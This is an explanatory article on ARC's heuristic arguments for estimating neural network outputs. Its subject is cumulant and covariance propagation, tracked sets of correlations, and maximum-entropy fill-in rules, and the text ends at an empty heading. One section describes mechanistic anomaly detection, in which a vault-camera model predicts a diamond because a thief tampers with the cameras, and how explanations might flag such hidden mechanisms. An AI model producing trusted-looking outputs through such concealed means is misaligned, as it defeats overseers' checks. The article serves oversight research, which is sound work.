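# Heuristic arguments as choices of which correlations to track in a model

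## Estimating by presuming independence

A neural network is a function that passes a list of numbers through layers of arithmetic and returns an output. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, usually come from training. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the output has a definite average, and heuristic arguments are a proposed way to explain why the average has the value it does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organization that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from acting against human interests, set out the idea in 2022 and has done most of the work on it since.

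The usual way to estimate the average is sampling, or Monte Carlo estimation, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. The expected squared error is the variance of a single output divided by the number of samples, regardless of the network's internal structure. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) point out in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* that sampling therefore works just as well on a program whose code has been scrambled, so a good sampled estimate is no sign that anyone understands the program. Sampling also does badly with rare events. Telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ runs.

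Deduction instead works forward from the weights and the input distribution to the output. For example, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a procedure that starts with Gaussian (normally distributed) inputs and computes statistics of each layer's values from those of the previous layer.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers a function of n bits whose average is 0 according to a rough deductive estimate. Someone then computes the function on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would report an average of 1, whereas a deductive estimator would report 100/2ⁿ, because it has only a hundred of the 2ⁿ terms in the average and no argument connecting them to the rest. If the function returns 1 everywhere, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, but the estimator cannot report 1 until someone supplies it.

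This looks like an unreasonable way to forecast, and Christiano and colleagues concede that a thousand consistent samples are more convincing than a heuristic estimate, since no overlooked consideration can overturn them. But they object that the samples show only that there is some reason for the result, without showing what it is.

Nobody has a formal definition of "deductive" (in later writing, ARC prefers "mechanistic"). *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* offers a working rule that a deductive method never assumes unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior. Such a method may still use randomness, for example to pick which parts of a calculation to do carefully. A deterministic program that picks its test inputs by a complicated formula breaks the rule, because it still infers the behavior it hasn't seen from the behavior it has.

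### Estimators and arguments

Christiano and colleagues model their definitions on proof checking. A proof verifier takes a statement and a purported proof, and outputs "true", "false" or nothing. A *heuristic estimator* is an efficient algorithm that takes a formally defined quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and always returns a best guess, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ), which further arguments may change. With no arguments, it returns a default estimate. A *heuristic argument* is an input that specifies which structure the estimator should take into account. The estimator accepts a set of arguments because no single one is decisive. If Alice has a reason to think X is large and Bob has a reason to think it is small, the estimator must combine the two.

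The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have. The estimate of a constant should be the constant itself, and the estimate of a sum should be the sum of the estimates. Given a proof that X is at least zero, the estimator should not return a negative number for X. Irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering relevant ones. If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of their product should be the product of their estimates. The paper reports no known estimator with all six properties.

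The requirements for a heuristic estimator deliberately leave out the demand that every valid argument improve the estimate. Take three unknown numbers, each +1 or −1, with an estimated sum of 0. A proof that the first is +1 moves the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, and a sound argument has doubled the error. Someone who selects arguments in order to mislead can usually succeed.

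### The default guess

The *presumption of independence* is the rule

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y],

where E stands for the average, for use whenever nobody has pointed out a relation between X and Y. The rule is not new. Christiano and colleagues credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in much the same form in 2012, and they borrow his example of twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two.

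A random integer up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, the probability of both is about 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. That number grows without limit as N increases, so the same reasoning gives probability 1 to the unproven claim that there are infinitely many twin primes.

One of any two consecutive integers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only case in which x and x + 1 are both prime. Yet the method gives the same estimate as before, N/(ln N)², and again a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. That probability accounts only for chance in how the primes fall, not for the possibility that the reasoner missed a relation between the two numbers.

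Accounting for relations between x and x + 2 also refines the twin-prime estimate without overturning it. Both are odd half the time, where independence would give a quarter, so parity doubles the estimate. The probability that neither is divisible by 3 is 1/3, where independence would give 4/9, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Together, the corrections for all primes multiply it by about 1.32. The estimate is much easier to get than a proof because it needs only the relations found so far, while a proof would have to exclude every further relation between x being prime and x + 2 being prime.

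For rare events, presuming independence can require far fewer samples than sampling the event directly. *Competing with sampling* describes an alarm that fires only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying these probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the alarm directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. But if the conditions are not independent and tend to occur together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of up to 10¹².

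### Covariances and cumulants

The *covariance* of two variables is the amount by which the default misses:

Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X] E[Y].

Presuming independence means setting the covariance to zero, which can give a wrong estimate even in trivial cases. If z is a standard Gaussian variable, with mean 0 and variance 1, the default estimate for the average of z × z is 0 × 0 = 0. The correct average is 1, which an estimator gets by including the covariance of z with itself.

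For products of three or more variables the corresponding statistic is the *joint cumulant*, written κ. It measures the part of the variables' joint behavior that smaller groups among them do not account for. The definition runs through partitions, the ways of dividing a set into non-overlapping blocks:

E[X₁X₂⋯Xₙ] = Σ (over all partitions of {1, …, n}) Π (over the blocks B of the partition) κ(Xᵢ : i in B).

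With one variable there is one partition, and κ(X) = E[X]. With two variables there are two partitions, so E[XY] = κ(X, Y) + E[X] E[Y], and κ(X, Y) must be the covariance. Three variables have five partitions:

E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + Cov(X, Y) E[Z] + Cov(X, Z) E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z) E[X] + E[X] E[Y] E[Z].

Solving for the one unfamiliar term gives the third cumulant in full:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X] E[Y] E[Z] − Cov(X, Y) E[Z] − Cov(X, Z) E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z) E[X].

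The joint cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) can be nonzero even when all the covariances are 0. For example, let X and Y be the results of two independent fair coin tosses, scored +1 and −1, and let Z = XY. All three means and all three covariances are 0, but XYZ = (XY)² is always 1. The average of XYZ therefore comes entirely from κ(X, Y, Z) = 1, and an estimator that uses only means and covariances would estimate that average as 0.

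Cumulants suit this purpose because any cumulant that mixes two independent groups of variables is zero. This follows from an equivalent definition, in which κ(X₁, …, Xₙ) is the coefficient of t₁t₂⋯tₙ in the power series of ln M, where M = E[exp(t₁X₁ + … + tₙXₙ)] is the moment generating function. If some of the variables are independent of the others, M is a product of two functions, one for each group, so ln M is a sum in which no term mixes the groups. For bounded variables, the converse also holds. If every cumulant that involves both X and Y is zero, including those in which either appears several times, then X and Y are independent.

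Presuming independence sets every mixed cumulant to zero, and we can change one of these values while leaving the others at zero. The rule "all unlisted cumulants are zero" therefore generalizes the original rule. It gives E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] when only the means are known, and it uses the covariances when they are known too. For example, suppose that A, B, C and D have mean 0, that Cov(A, B) = Cov(C, D) = 1, and that the other covariances between them are 0. Multiplying the means would give E[ABCD] = 0. The partition formula with a fourth cumulant of zero gives 1, from the partition that pairs A with B and C with D.

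The rule is exact for jointly Gaussian variables. Their ln M is a quadratic polynomial, with the means as its linear coefficients and the covariances in its quadratic part, so all their cumulants above the second are zero. Setting an unknown third cumulant to zero therefore gives the same average of XYZ as assuming that the three variables are jointly Gaussian. The Gaussian has the greatest entropy of all distributions with given means and covariances, which is one reason to think it adds the least beyond what is known. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless call the zero guess better than nothing and say they do not believe it is the right one.

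### An argument as a list

In the proposal of Christiano and colleagues, a heuristic argument consists of a list of the pairs, triples or larger groups of variables whose covariances and cumulants the estimator should compute. This list is called the *tracked set*. The estimator works through the network's definition from input to output, using rules that depend on the operation at each step, and enters zero for any term it needs that is not on the list. The list contains no numerical values, so an argument cannot directly specify a false covariance value, though a badly chosen list can still produce a bad estimate. The estimator combines two arguments by taking the union of their lists. If the list is empty, the estimator tracks only the means and treats every quantity in the network as unrelated to every other.

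The paper presented this as an illustration of what a heuristic argument could look like, without claiming that it could express good arguments about realistic networks. It was already known that the method could return impossible values, such as a negative average for a square. ARC has since considered other forms of heuristic argument. *A Mike's-Eye View* reports, as a current best guess, that certain kinds of compressed description convey a network's structure best. The idea of choosing terms has survived, though. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, ARC suspects that estimates for trained networks will need "advice" about which higher-order terms to track.

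### Why the reason matters

Two models can produce the same output through different computations, and so can one model on different inputs. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. It predicts a picture of a diamond on one input because the diamond will stay where it is, and the same picture on another because a thief will tamper with the cameras. Comparing the predicted pictures cannot distinguish the two cases. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model's internal computation represents about the world when its predictions do not reveal it.

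ARC's plan was to explain, from the weights and the inputs, why the diamond appears in the predictions on a set of trusted examples without tampering. ARC would then check whether the same explanation covers a new input. Mark Xu, a co-author of the 2022 paper, described a numerical version in a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. If one argument accounts for 99.9% of the variance in a model's behavior during training, the next step is to search for another that also accounts for 99.9% but fails to explain the model's output on the new input. If such an argument exists, the new output depends on a part of the model that was responsible for only about a thousandth of the ordinary variation, which is grounds for suspicion.

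Filan objected that harmless novelty might look just as suspicious. A model that writes news reports will eventually have to cover an event unlike any in its training, which should not set off an alarm. Xu replied that a model which reports the new event by its old methods should count as using the same mechanism, but he admitted that he could only sketch what "same" means here. He also thought the most likely outcome was that the whole program would yield nothing.

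*A Mike's-Eye View* describes the detection scheme as "mostly on the back burner" and says that nobody had yet turned it into a well-defined conjecture. *Returning to ARC*, a post by the organization's returning executive director, still lists using mechanistic explanations to detect misalignment as part of the agenda. The more immediate target is the estimation problem itself, especially for harmful outputs so rare that sampling might never produce one. A usable estimate of this kind would not require a definition of when two outputs happen for the same reason.

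## A small arithmetic circuit: an argument as a list of pairs

Christiano and colleagues worked out their list format on arithmetic circuits, which are much simpler than neural networks. An arithmetic circuit is a numbered sequence of nodes, each holding a number. A node can be an input, a fixed constant, or the sum or product of two earlier nodes. The last node is the output. The inputs z₁, z₂, … are independent standard Gaussian variables, and the task is to estimate the average output.

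Every such circuit computes a polynomial, so we can average its output by multiplying the polynomial out and averaging each term, though this soon becomes impractical as circuits grow. A circuit for (1 + z₁)(1 + z₂)⋯(1 + zₙ) needs only 2n − 1 sums and products, but the expanded polynomial has 2ⁿ terms. The methods below avoid the expansion by going through the nodes in order and keeping a limited set of statistics about them.

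### Means only

*Mean propagation* keeps one number per node, an estimate of its mean. A constant's mean is the constant, and an input's mean is 0. The method estimates the mean of a sum by adding the two estimated means, which is correct whenever both estimates are. It estimates the mean of a product by presuming the two factors are independent and multiplying their estimates.

The paper's example is a circuit for (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂). It has six nodes: the inputs z₁ and z₂, the constant 1, the sums s = 1 + z₂ and t = z₁ + z₂, and the output ts. The estimated means of s and t are 1 and 0, so the estimate for the output is 0 × 1 = 0. Multiplying out gives z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ + z₂². The first three terms average 0 and the last averages 1, so the true mean is 1. The error comes entirely from the final gate, where the method treats t and s as uncorrelated although both contain z₂.

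Christiano and colleagues expect mean propagation to beat an estimator that always answers 0, but add that it is hard to define a formal sense in which this is true.

### Means and covariances

*Covariance propagation* also keeps the variance of each node and its covariance with every earlier node. A constant has zero variance and zero covariance with everything. An input has variance 1 and zero covariance with earlier nodes. If k = a + b, then for any earlier node j:

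E[k] = E[a] + E[b]

Cov(k, j) = Cov(a, j) + Cov(b, j)

Var(k) = Var(a) + 2 Cov(a, b) + Var(b).

If k = ab, the rules are:

E[k] = E[a] E[b] + Cov(a, b)

Cov(k, j) = Cov(a, j) E[b] + Cov(b, j) E[a]

Var(k) = Cov(a, b)² + 2 Cov(a, b) E[a] E[b] + Var(a) Var(b) + Var(a) E[b]² + Var(b) E[a]².

The three rules for sums and the rule for the mean of a product are exact. Only the last two lines involve guesswork. The true covariance of ab with j also includes the third cumulant κ(a, b, j), which the method sets to zero. The variance rule is likewise exact if a and b are jointly Gaussian and a guess otherwise. Besides the argument from maximum entropy, Christiano and colleagues give a simpler reason for the Gaussian assumption, which is that nothing indicates whether a departure from it would raise or lower the estimate.

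In the six-node circuit, covariance propagation gets the right answer through three covariances. The input z₂ has variance 1, so

Cov(z₂, z₂) = 1.

Since s = 1 + z₂ and the constant contributes nothing,

Cov(s, z₂) = Cov(1, z₂) + Cov(z₂, z₂) = 0 + 1 = 1.

Since t = z₁ + z₂, and z₁ has no covariance with s,

Cov(t, s) = Cov(z₁, s) + Cov(z₂, s) = 0 + 1 = 1.

The estimate for the output is then E[t] E[s] + Cov(t, s) = 0 × 1 + 1 = 1.

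*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) compares covariance propagation to assumed density filtering, an established method of statistical inference. Assumed density filtering updates a distribution after each new measurement, then replaces the result with the Gaussian that has the same means and covariances. Covariance propagation makes the same replacement after each step of a computation, with no measurements involved.

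### Choosing the pairs

The six nodes form 21 pairs, counting each node paired with itself. Thirteen of these pairs have a nonzero covariance, and covariance propagation computes all thirteen, including the output's variance, which it correctly gives as 5. But the estimated mean depends on only three of them. *Sparse covariance propagation* exploits this by computing covariances only for the pairs in the tracked set and setting the rest to 0. It otherwise follows the same rules, and it always computes the means.

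For the six-node circuit, the argument {(z₂, z₂), (s, z₂), (t, s)} is enough to give the true value. Removing any one of the three pairs returns the estimate to 0:

| Tracked set | Cov(s, z₂) | Cov(t, s) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all three pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| without (z₂, z₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| without (s, z₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| without (t, s) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The argument is that z₂ varies, s varies with it, and t therefore varies with s. When one factor of the output is above its average, the other tends to be too, which raises the average of their product by exactly the variance of z₂. The explanation does not involve the other input, z₁, or the constant 1, which shifts s without making it vary.

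The right list depends on the order in which the circuit's nodes are numbered. The rules always break up the later of two nodes, and t comes after s, so the estimate of the covariance of t and s depends on the pair (s, z₂). Listing (t, z₂) instead would leave the estimate at 0, even though the covariance of t and z₂ is 1. If t came before s, the list would need (t, z₂), and (s, z₂) would be useless.

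The union of two arguments can have more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose Alice lists (z₂, z₂) and (s, z₂), while Bob lists only (t, s). Each argument alone gives 0, but their union contains the whole chain and gives 1.

Arguments can also shift the estimate in opposite directions. For example, (z₁ + z₂)(z₁ − z₂) equals z₁² − z₂² and averages 0. The circuit again has the node t = z₁ + z₂, and it forms the second factor, d, by adding z₁ to −1 × z₂. Alice lists the pairs (z₁, z₁), (d, z₁) and (t, d), which connect the two factors through z₁, and the estimate rises to 1. Bob lists the pairs that connect them through z₂, where the covariance is negative, and his argument alone gives −1. The union of their lists gives 0, which is the true value and also the estimate with no argument. A careful person might point out all three of Alice's covariances, but listing them without Bob's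 makes the estimate worse. An incomplete list can even make the estimator wrong about a covariance on the list. With Alice's list, it estimates Cov(t, d) as 1, but the true value is 0.

Full covariance propagation tracks every pair, so there is no choice of pairs to serve as its argument. Wu gives two possible interpretations. One is that there is no longer an argument, because the designer has built the relevant insight into the estimator. The other is that the argument is the designer's decision about which statistics to keep. In that case, tracking every pair is itself an argument, though a very long one that doesn't depend on the particular circuit.

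### A correlation among three nodes

Some circuits defeat covariance propagation even when it tracks every pair. Let

x = z₁z₂, y = x z₁, output = y z₂.

The output equals z₁²z₂², and since the inputs are independent, its average is 1 × 1 = 1.

Covariance propagation starts with x, whose mean is E[z₁] E[z₂] + Cov(z₁, z₂) = 0. The covariances of x with z₁ and with z₂ also come out as 0, which is correct. The mean of y is then E[x] E[z₁] + Cov(x, z₁) = 0, also correct. The mistake comes with the covariance of y and z₂. The product rule gives

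Cov(y, z₂) = Cov(x, z₂) E[z₁] + Cov(z₁, z₂) E[x] = 0,

but y = z₁²z₂, which always has the same sign as z₂, and the true covariance is 1. The estimate for the output is therefore 0 when it should be 1. No choice of pairs can repair this, because every covariance that enters the formula is already correct.

The missing term is κ(x, z₁, z₂). As in the coin example, no two of these three variables are correlated, but one is the product of the other two. The means are 0, so the cumulant equals the average of x z₁z₂, which is the average of z₁²z₂², or 1. If the argument also lists the triple (x, z₁, z₂), the estimator can put this value into the rule for y:

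Cov(y, z₂) = κ(x, z₁, z₂) + Cov(x, z₂) E[z₁] + Cov(z₁, z₂) E[x] = 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.

The estimate for the output becomes 1.

The argument needs a triple because of how this circuit computes the polynomial. A circuit that squares z₁ and z₂ separately and then multiplies the squares has the same output for every input. Covariance propagation gives the correct average for that circuit, because each square has mean 1 and the two squares are independent. An argument in this format explains a circuit's average output through the steps of its computation, so two circuits for the same function can need different arguments.

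The same example shows that tracking more correlations can give a worse estimate than tracking fewer, even without a selective list. If we extend the circuit to subtract z₁² from y z₂, its average becomes 1 − 1 = 0. Covariance propagation gets the average of z₁² right but that of y z₂ wrong, and returns −1. Mean propagation gets both wrong, but the errors cancel and it returns 0. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to construct circuits on which covariance propagation does worse than nothing.

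### Lists of any length

*Cumulant propagation* extends the method to groups of any size. One version tracks all cumulants up to a fixed order. In the sparse version, an argument is a list of tuples of one or more nodes, and a tuple may repeat a node. In the paper's pseudocode, the list must include even the means, as one-entry tuples, and the estimator treats any missing mean as 0.

The rules come from expanding the latest node in a tuple. Write C for the other nodes in the tuple. If the latest node is a sum, the cumulant splits in two:

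κ(a + b, C) = κ(a, C) + κ(b, C).

If the latest node is a product, the formula is

κ(ab, C) = κ(a, b, C) + Σ κ(a, A) κ(b, B),

where the sum runs over all ways of dividing C into two parts A and B, either of which may be empty. (The printed pseudocode has a in both factors of the sum, evidently a misprint for a and b.) When C is empty, the formula reduces to E[ab] = Cov(a, b) + E[a] E[b]. When C is a single node j, it gives the covariance rule for products with the third cumulant included.

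The whole procedure is as follows.

1. Within each tuple, put the latest node first. Then sort the tuples so that those made of earlier nodes come before those made of later ones.
2. Set every cumulant on the list to 0.
3. Go through the list in order. If the first node of a tuple is a constant, its cumulant is that constant when the tuple has one entry and 0 otherwise. If the first node is an input, the cumulant is 1 when the tuple consists of that input twice and 0 otherwise. If it is a sum or a product, apply the formula above.
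4. Whenever a formula requires another cumulant, look it up on the list. If it isn't there, use 0.
5. Return the mean of the output node.

For the circuit with output y z₂, a list of five tuples is enough: (z₁, z₁), (z₂, z₂), (x, z₁, z₂), (y, z₂) and the output by itself. The first two have the value 1. The triple comes next, and since x = z₁z₂, the product formula gives

κ(x, z₁, z₂) = κ(z₁, z₂, z₁, z₂) + κ(z₁, z₁) κ(z₂, z₂) + κ(z₁, z₂) κ(z₂, z₁) + two terms that contain the mean of an input.

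Only the second term on the right is nonzero, and it equals 1 × 1 = 1. This value then passes to κ(y, z₂) and from there to the mean of the output.

Both formulas hold exactly for any random variables with finite moments, so the only error comes from the estimator using zero for a missing tuple. If the list contains every nonzero cumulant the expansion requires, the estimate is exact, as it is for the five tuples above. For other input distributions, only the rule for inputs has to change.

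A list of all means and all pairs does not quite reproduce covariance propagation, because it gives a different variance for a product k = ab. The product formula expands Var(k) into κ(k, a, b) and terms that involve means. Without the triple (k, a, b), the estimator omits the contribution Var(a) Var(b) + Cov(a, b)². For x = z₁z₂, it estimates the variance as 0, while the special rule in covariance propagation gives the correct value of 1. Adding the triple (x, z₁, z₂) to the list corrects the estimate.

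Products make long tuples necessary, because each time the estimator expands a product, the formula requires a cumulant with one more entry. Repeated squaring shows how fast the tuples can grow. Let u = z², v = u² and w = v², so that w = z⁸. Covariance propagation gives the correct means for u and v, which are 1 and 3. But it estimates the variance of v as 16 when it is actually 96, so it estimates the mean of w as 3² + 16 = 25 when it is actually 105. Getting the correct mean requires the variance of v, which depends on the fourth cumulant of u, κ(u, u, u, u). Squaring once more would bring in the eighth cumulant of u.

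### Running time

Mean propagation takes one step per node. Covariance propagation takes time proportional to n² for a circuit with n nodes, since there are about n²/2 pairs. The sparse version takes time proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of listed pairs. As the list grows to include all pairs, the sparse estimate approaches that of full covariance propagation, at a rate that depends on the circuit and on whether the list includes the important covariances.

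The saving is modest for pairs, at best from n² to n, but it matters more for larger groups. A circuit with 1,000 nodes has about 500,000 pairs, 167 million triples and 42 billion groups of four, counting groups with repeated nodes. Christiano and colleagues point out that when the important cumulants are of very high order, a well-chosen list can reduce the running time from exponential to polynomial.

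Applying the product formula directly takes a lot of computation, because a tuple with r entries leaves r − 1 nodes to divide into two groups, which can be done in 2ʳ⁻¹ ways. Most of the resulting terms contain an unlisted cumulant and so are zero. Christiano and colleagues state that an implementation that considers only the nonzero terms can run in time roughly proportional to the square of the length of the list.

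These figures include the work of using a list but not the work of finding one. In the six-node circuit, it is easy to see which pairs matter. For a large circuit, the paper assumes that the argument is supplied from elsewhere, just as a proof verifier is given a proof to check.

### The six desired properties

Christiano and colleagues report that cumulant propagation has all but one of their six desired properties. It lacks respect for proofs, because it can estimate a negative average for a square. Most of the other five follow directly from the rules. Constant nodes have their own rule. Estimates are linear because the sum rule adds means, and because multiplying a node by a constant, which has no covariance with anything, multiplies its mean. The order and repetition of arguments make no difference because arguments are combined as a union of sets. Setting unlisted covariances to zero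 is the presumption of independence. If an argument is irrelevant because it lists two nodes that have no bearing on the output, it only adds a number that no later step uses.

The property about irrelevant arguments is less secure than the others because the 2022 paper states it only informally. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that "irrelevant" appears to be difficult to define, and gives an example in which irrelevant inequalities change an estimate. The example uses Boolean circuits, whose nodes hold 0 or 1, so the average output is a probability. The estimator returns the center of the region of probability assignments consistent with the proofs it has received. With no information about three circuits, it returns 1/2 for each. It then receives inequalities that relate the three to a fourth circuit, which outputs 1 exactly when all three do. These inequalities hold for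 any three circuits, so they give no information specific to these three, yet the estimate for the first circuit moves from 1/2 to 14/25. Sparse covariance propagation avoids this particular fault because it computes forward from the inputs, so adding a node downstream cannot change the estimate for an earlier one.

The same work describes an estimator for Boolean circuits with the opposite strengths. It is linear and respects proofs, but it chooses arbitrarily among the probability assignments that fit the proofs. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* proves that no polynomial-time estimator can be linear, respect proofs and keep every probability estimate between 0 and 1 unless the complexity classes P and PP are equal, which computer scientists consider very unlikely. Cumulant propagation, too, can give probability estimates outside that range.

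The proof shows that such an estimator could solve a counting problem that nobody expects to solve in polynomial time. The problem concerns logical formulas made of k clauses, where each clause names three true-or-false variables and holds if at least one of them has the value the clause specifies. The proof treats these specified values as inputs too. Over all settings of the variables and specified values together, the fraction that satisfies the formula is exactly (7/8)ᵏ, and this has a short proof. The estimator receives that proof, along with 8k short proofs that a formula fails whenever one of its clauses does. Linearity and the lower limit of 0 then force the estimate to be 0 for every setting that fails the formula. The estimate for each satisfying setting is at most 1, and all the estimates must average (7/8)ᵏ, so each satisfying setting must get exactly 1. The estimator is therefore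 correct on every setting, and by linearity it also gives the correct fraction of variable settings that satisfy any one formula, which solves the counting problem.

This theorem shows that conditions which look harmless individually can be impossible to meet together with a reasonable amount of computation. It does not rule out an estimator with the original six properties, since those require an estimate to respect a bound only when an argument proves it. Later proposals have moved toward other conditions. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) defines one called iterated estimation. If an estimator is given only some of the arguments and estimates what its output would be given all of them, the result should equal its current estimate. A companion condition, error orthogonality, reflects the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own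 errors. Wu wrote in 2025 that there was still no satisfactory list of requirements, let alone an estimator that meets one.

### What the method had to show for itself

The only empirical support in the 2022 paper is two remarks. Christiano and colleagues say that covariance propagation often gave much more reasonable estimates than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, and that tracking higher cumulants continued to improve the estimates but took more computation. They publish no experiments for either claim, so a reader cannot tell how large the improvements were or how often they occurred. Both remarks are about tracking more terms, so neither is evidence that a short, selective list can give a good estimate for a realistic computation. ARC has since published measurements for one class of networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs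 more efficiently than sampling*, which credits the method to this appendix.

A theoretical guarantee would need some assumption about which circuits the estimator will be given. Christiano and colleagues considered proving results for random circuits drawn from a particular distribution, but objected that these results would be specific to that distribution and might not apply to any realistic circuit.

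Christiano and colleagues consider the method inadequate. Jenner (2022), who had no part in the work, describes cumulant propagation in the summary *ARC paper* as their paper's one attempt at a formalization, and also notes that it can behave pathologically. Christiano and colleagues did not want to discard it, though, because a nonzero covariance seemed to them a real reason to change an estimate. Their research priority became finding an estimator that accounts for the same correlations without contradicting simple proofs.

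## A chain of correlated variables: what to assume about omitted terms

Besides a list of pairs, an estimator needs a *fill-in rule*, which supplies a value for every covariance not on the list. Sparse covariance propagation sets these covariances to zero, which did no harm in the six-node circuit because they had no effect on the mean of the output. But when the listed covariances are large, setting the others to zero can contradict simple proofs.

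Christiano and colleagues give an example with three variables. X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z) are both 0.9, and Cov(X, Z) is not on the list. Multiplying out a square gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4 Cov(X, Y) − 4 Cov(Y, Z) + 2 Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 Cov(X, Z).

We can't work out anything more from the list without a rule for filling in the omitted terms. Setting them to zero gives −1.2 for the average of a square, which can't be negative.

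All the listed values are correct. The mistake is to presume that X and Z are unrelated when both of them closely follow Y. To see which values are possible, write c for Cov(X, Z). The determinant of a covariance matrix can never be negative, and here it equals

0.19² − (c − 0.81)².

So c must lie between 0.62 and 1, and the true average of the square between 0.04 and 0.8.

When the listed correlations are weaker, the omitted covariance can take a wider range of values. If both listed covariances equal some positive number r, the third can be zero as long as r is at most about 0.71. For longer chains with only neighboring pairs listed, the limit on r falls toward 0.5 as the chain grows.

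### The maximum-entropy guess

A better rule is to fill in the value that gives the joint distribution the greatest entropy. That distribution is Gaussian, and the entropy of a Gaussian increases with the determinant of its covariance matrix. The determinant above is largest at c = 0.81. The general formula for three variables is

Cov(X, Z) = Cov(X, Y) Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Y).

The estimate for the square becomes −1.2 + 1.62 = 0.42, the middle of the possible range.

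This rule is still a presumption of independence, applied to different quantities. We can split X into 0.9Y and a remainder that is uncorrelated with Y, and do the same for Z. We then presume that the two remainders are unrelated, so X and Z vary together only because both depend on Y. Christiano and colleagues think this is quite likely the right guess. The resulting estimates also match an actual distribution, so the estimate for the square of any polynomial in X, Y and Z is at least zero. The guess can still be wrong by up to 0.19 in either direction.

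The same authors extend the example to a chain of five variables y₁, …, y₅, again with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 between neighbors. The goal is to estimate the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅. The five variances contribute 5 and the four neighboring pairs contribute −2 × 4 × 0.9 = −7.2, so setting the unspecified covariances to zero gives an estimate of −2.2.

The maximum-entropy guess for two variables k steps apart is 0.9ᵏ. That adds three more contributions:

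| Steps apart | Number of pairs | Covariance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.81 | +4.86 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.729 | −2.916 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6561 | +1.3122 |

The total is about 1.06. Filling in zeros looks worse for longer chains. With 100 variables, it gives −78.2, while the maximum-entropy guess gives about 5.8.

### Why trees are cheap

A chain of m variables has about m²/2 covariances, but the maximum-entropy estimate does not require computing them all. Suppose we add up the terms of the alternating sum one at a time. We need to keep only two numbers: V, the variance of the sum so far, and C, its covariance with the latest variable. In the chain above, the covariance of the sum with the next variable is 0.9C, since the next variable is related to the earlier ones only through the latest. If the next variable enters with sign s, which is +1 or −1, the updates are

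V → V + 2s(0.9C) + 1

C → 0.9C + s.

Both numbers start at 1. V then takes the values 0.2, 1.02, 0.382 and 1.0562, and the last value matches the total above. The work is proportional to m.

The method also works when the tracked pairs form a tree, meaning that if a line is drawn between the two variables in each pair, the lines connect all the variables without forming a loop. Exactly one path then joins any two variables, and their maximum-entropy covariance is the product of the covariances along that path, divided by the variances of the variables in between. The calculation starts at the ends of the branches and combines results where branches meet, so its running time is still proportional to the number of variables.

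If the listed pairs of variables form a loop, their covariances may be inconsistent. Suppose four variables of variance 1 form a ring, with covariances of 0.9 on three sides and 0 on the fourth. Each covariance is possible by itself, but the three values of 0.9 force the fourth to be at least 0.216. Such conflicts can arise in a deep circuit because even the listed covariances are estimates, whereas exact covariances are always consistent.

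Mathematicians study this as matrix completion. A symmetric matrix is *positive semidefinite* if it can be the covariance matrix of some variables, and the problem is to fill in missing entries so that the whole matrix is positive semidefinite. *Matrix completion and semidefinite matrices* (2021) discusses an explicit completion for two overlapping blocks of known entries. The three-variable chain is a small case, with two blocks that overlap in Y. Checking small blocks is often easier than checking the whole matrix, and *Approximate PSD-Completion for Generalized Chordal Graphs* (2021) examines whether, for more complicated patterns, it is enough to guarantee that an approximate completion exists.

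### Truncating, or tracking everything

A cruder repair is to replace a negative estimate with zero whenever someone proves that the quantity is a sum of squares. Christiano and colleagues find this highly unsatisfying, because it discards the information behind the estimate and returns a value at the limit of what is possible. In the three-variable example, zero is slightly outside the possible range, because an average of 0 would require Cov(X, Z) = 0.6, which would make the average of (X + Z − 1.8Y)² equal to −0.04.

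Truncation also breaks linearity. With Cov(X, Z) set to zero, the estimate for (X + 2Y + Z)² is 13.2. Truncation sets the estimate for (X − 2Y + Z)² to 0, so the two estimates add up to 13.2. But the two squares add up to 2(X + Z)² + 8Y², and the same method estimates this as 12.

Tracking the covariance of every pair of nodes avoids negative estimates for the average of a squared node. Full covariance propagation treats a product ab as the weighted sum E[b]a + E[a]b plus independent noise, so its matrix is always the covariance matrix of some possible set of variables. But it takes n² time, which tracking only a short list of pairs was meant to avoid.

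Even then, the estimates can contradict proofs. In the earlier circuit with x = z₁z₂, full covariance propagation estimates the average of x × x as 1 and the average of (x z₁) z₂ as 0, though the two products are equal for every input. An estimator that is linear and respects proofs would have to give both the same estimate once given a proof that they are equal.

### A missing sixth cumulant

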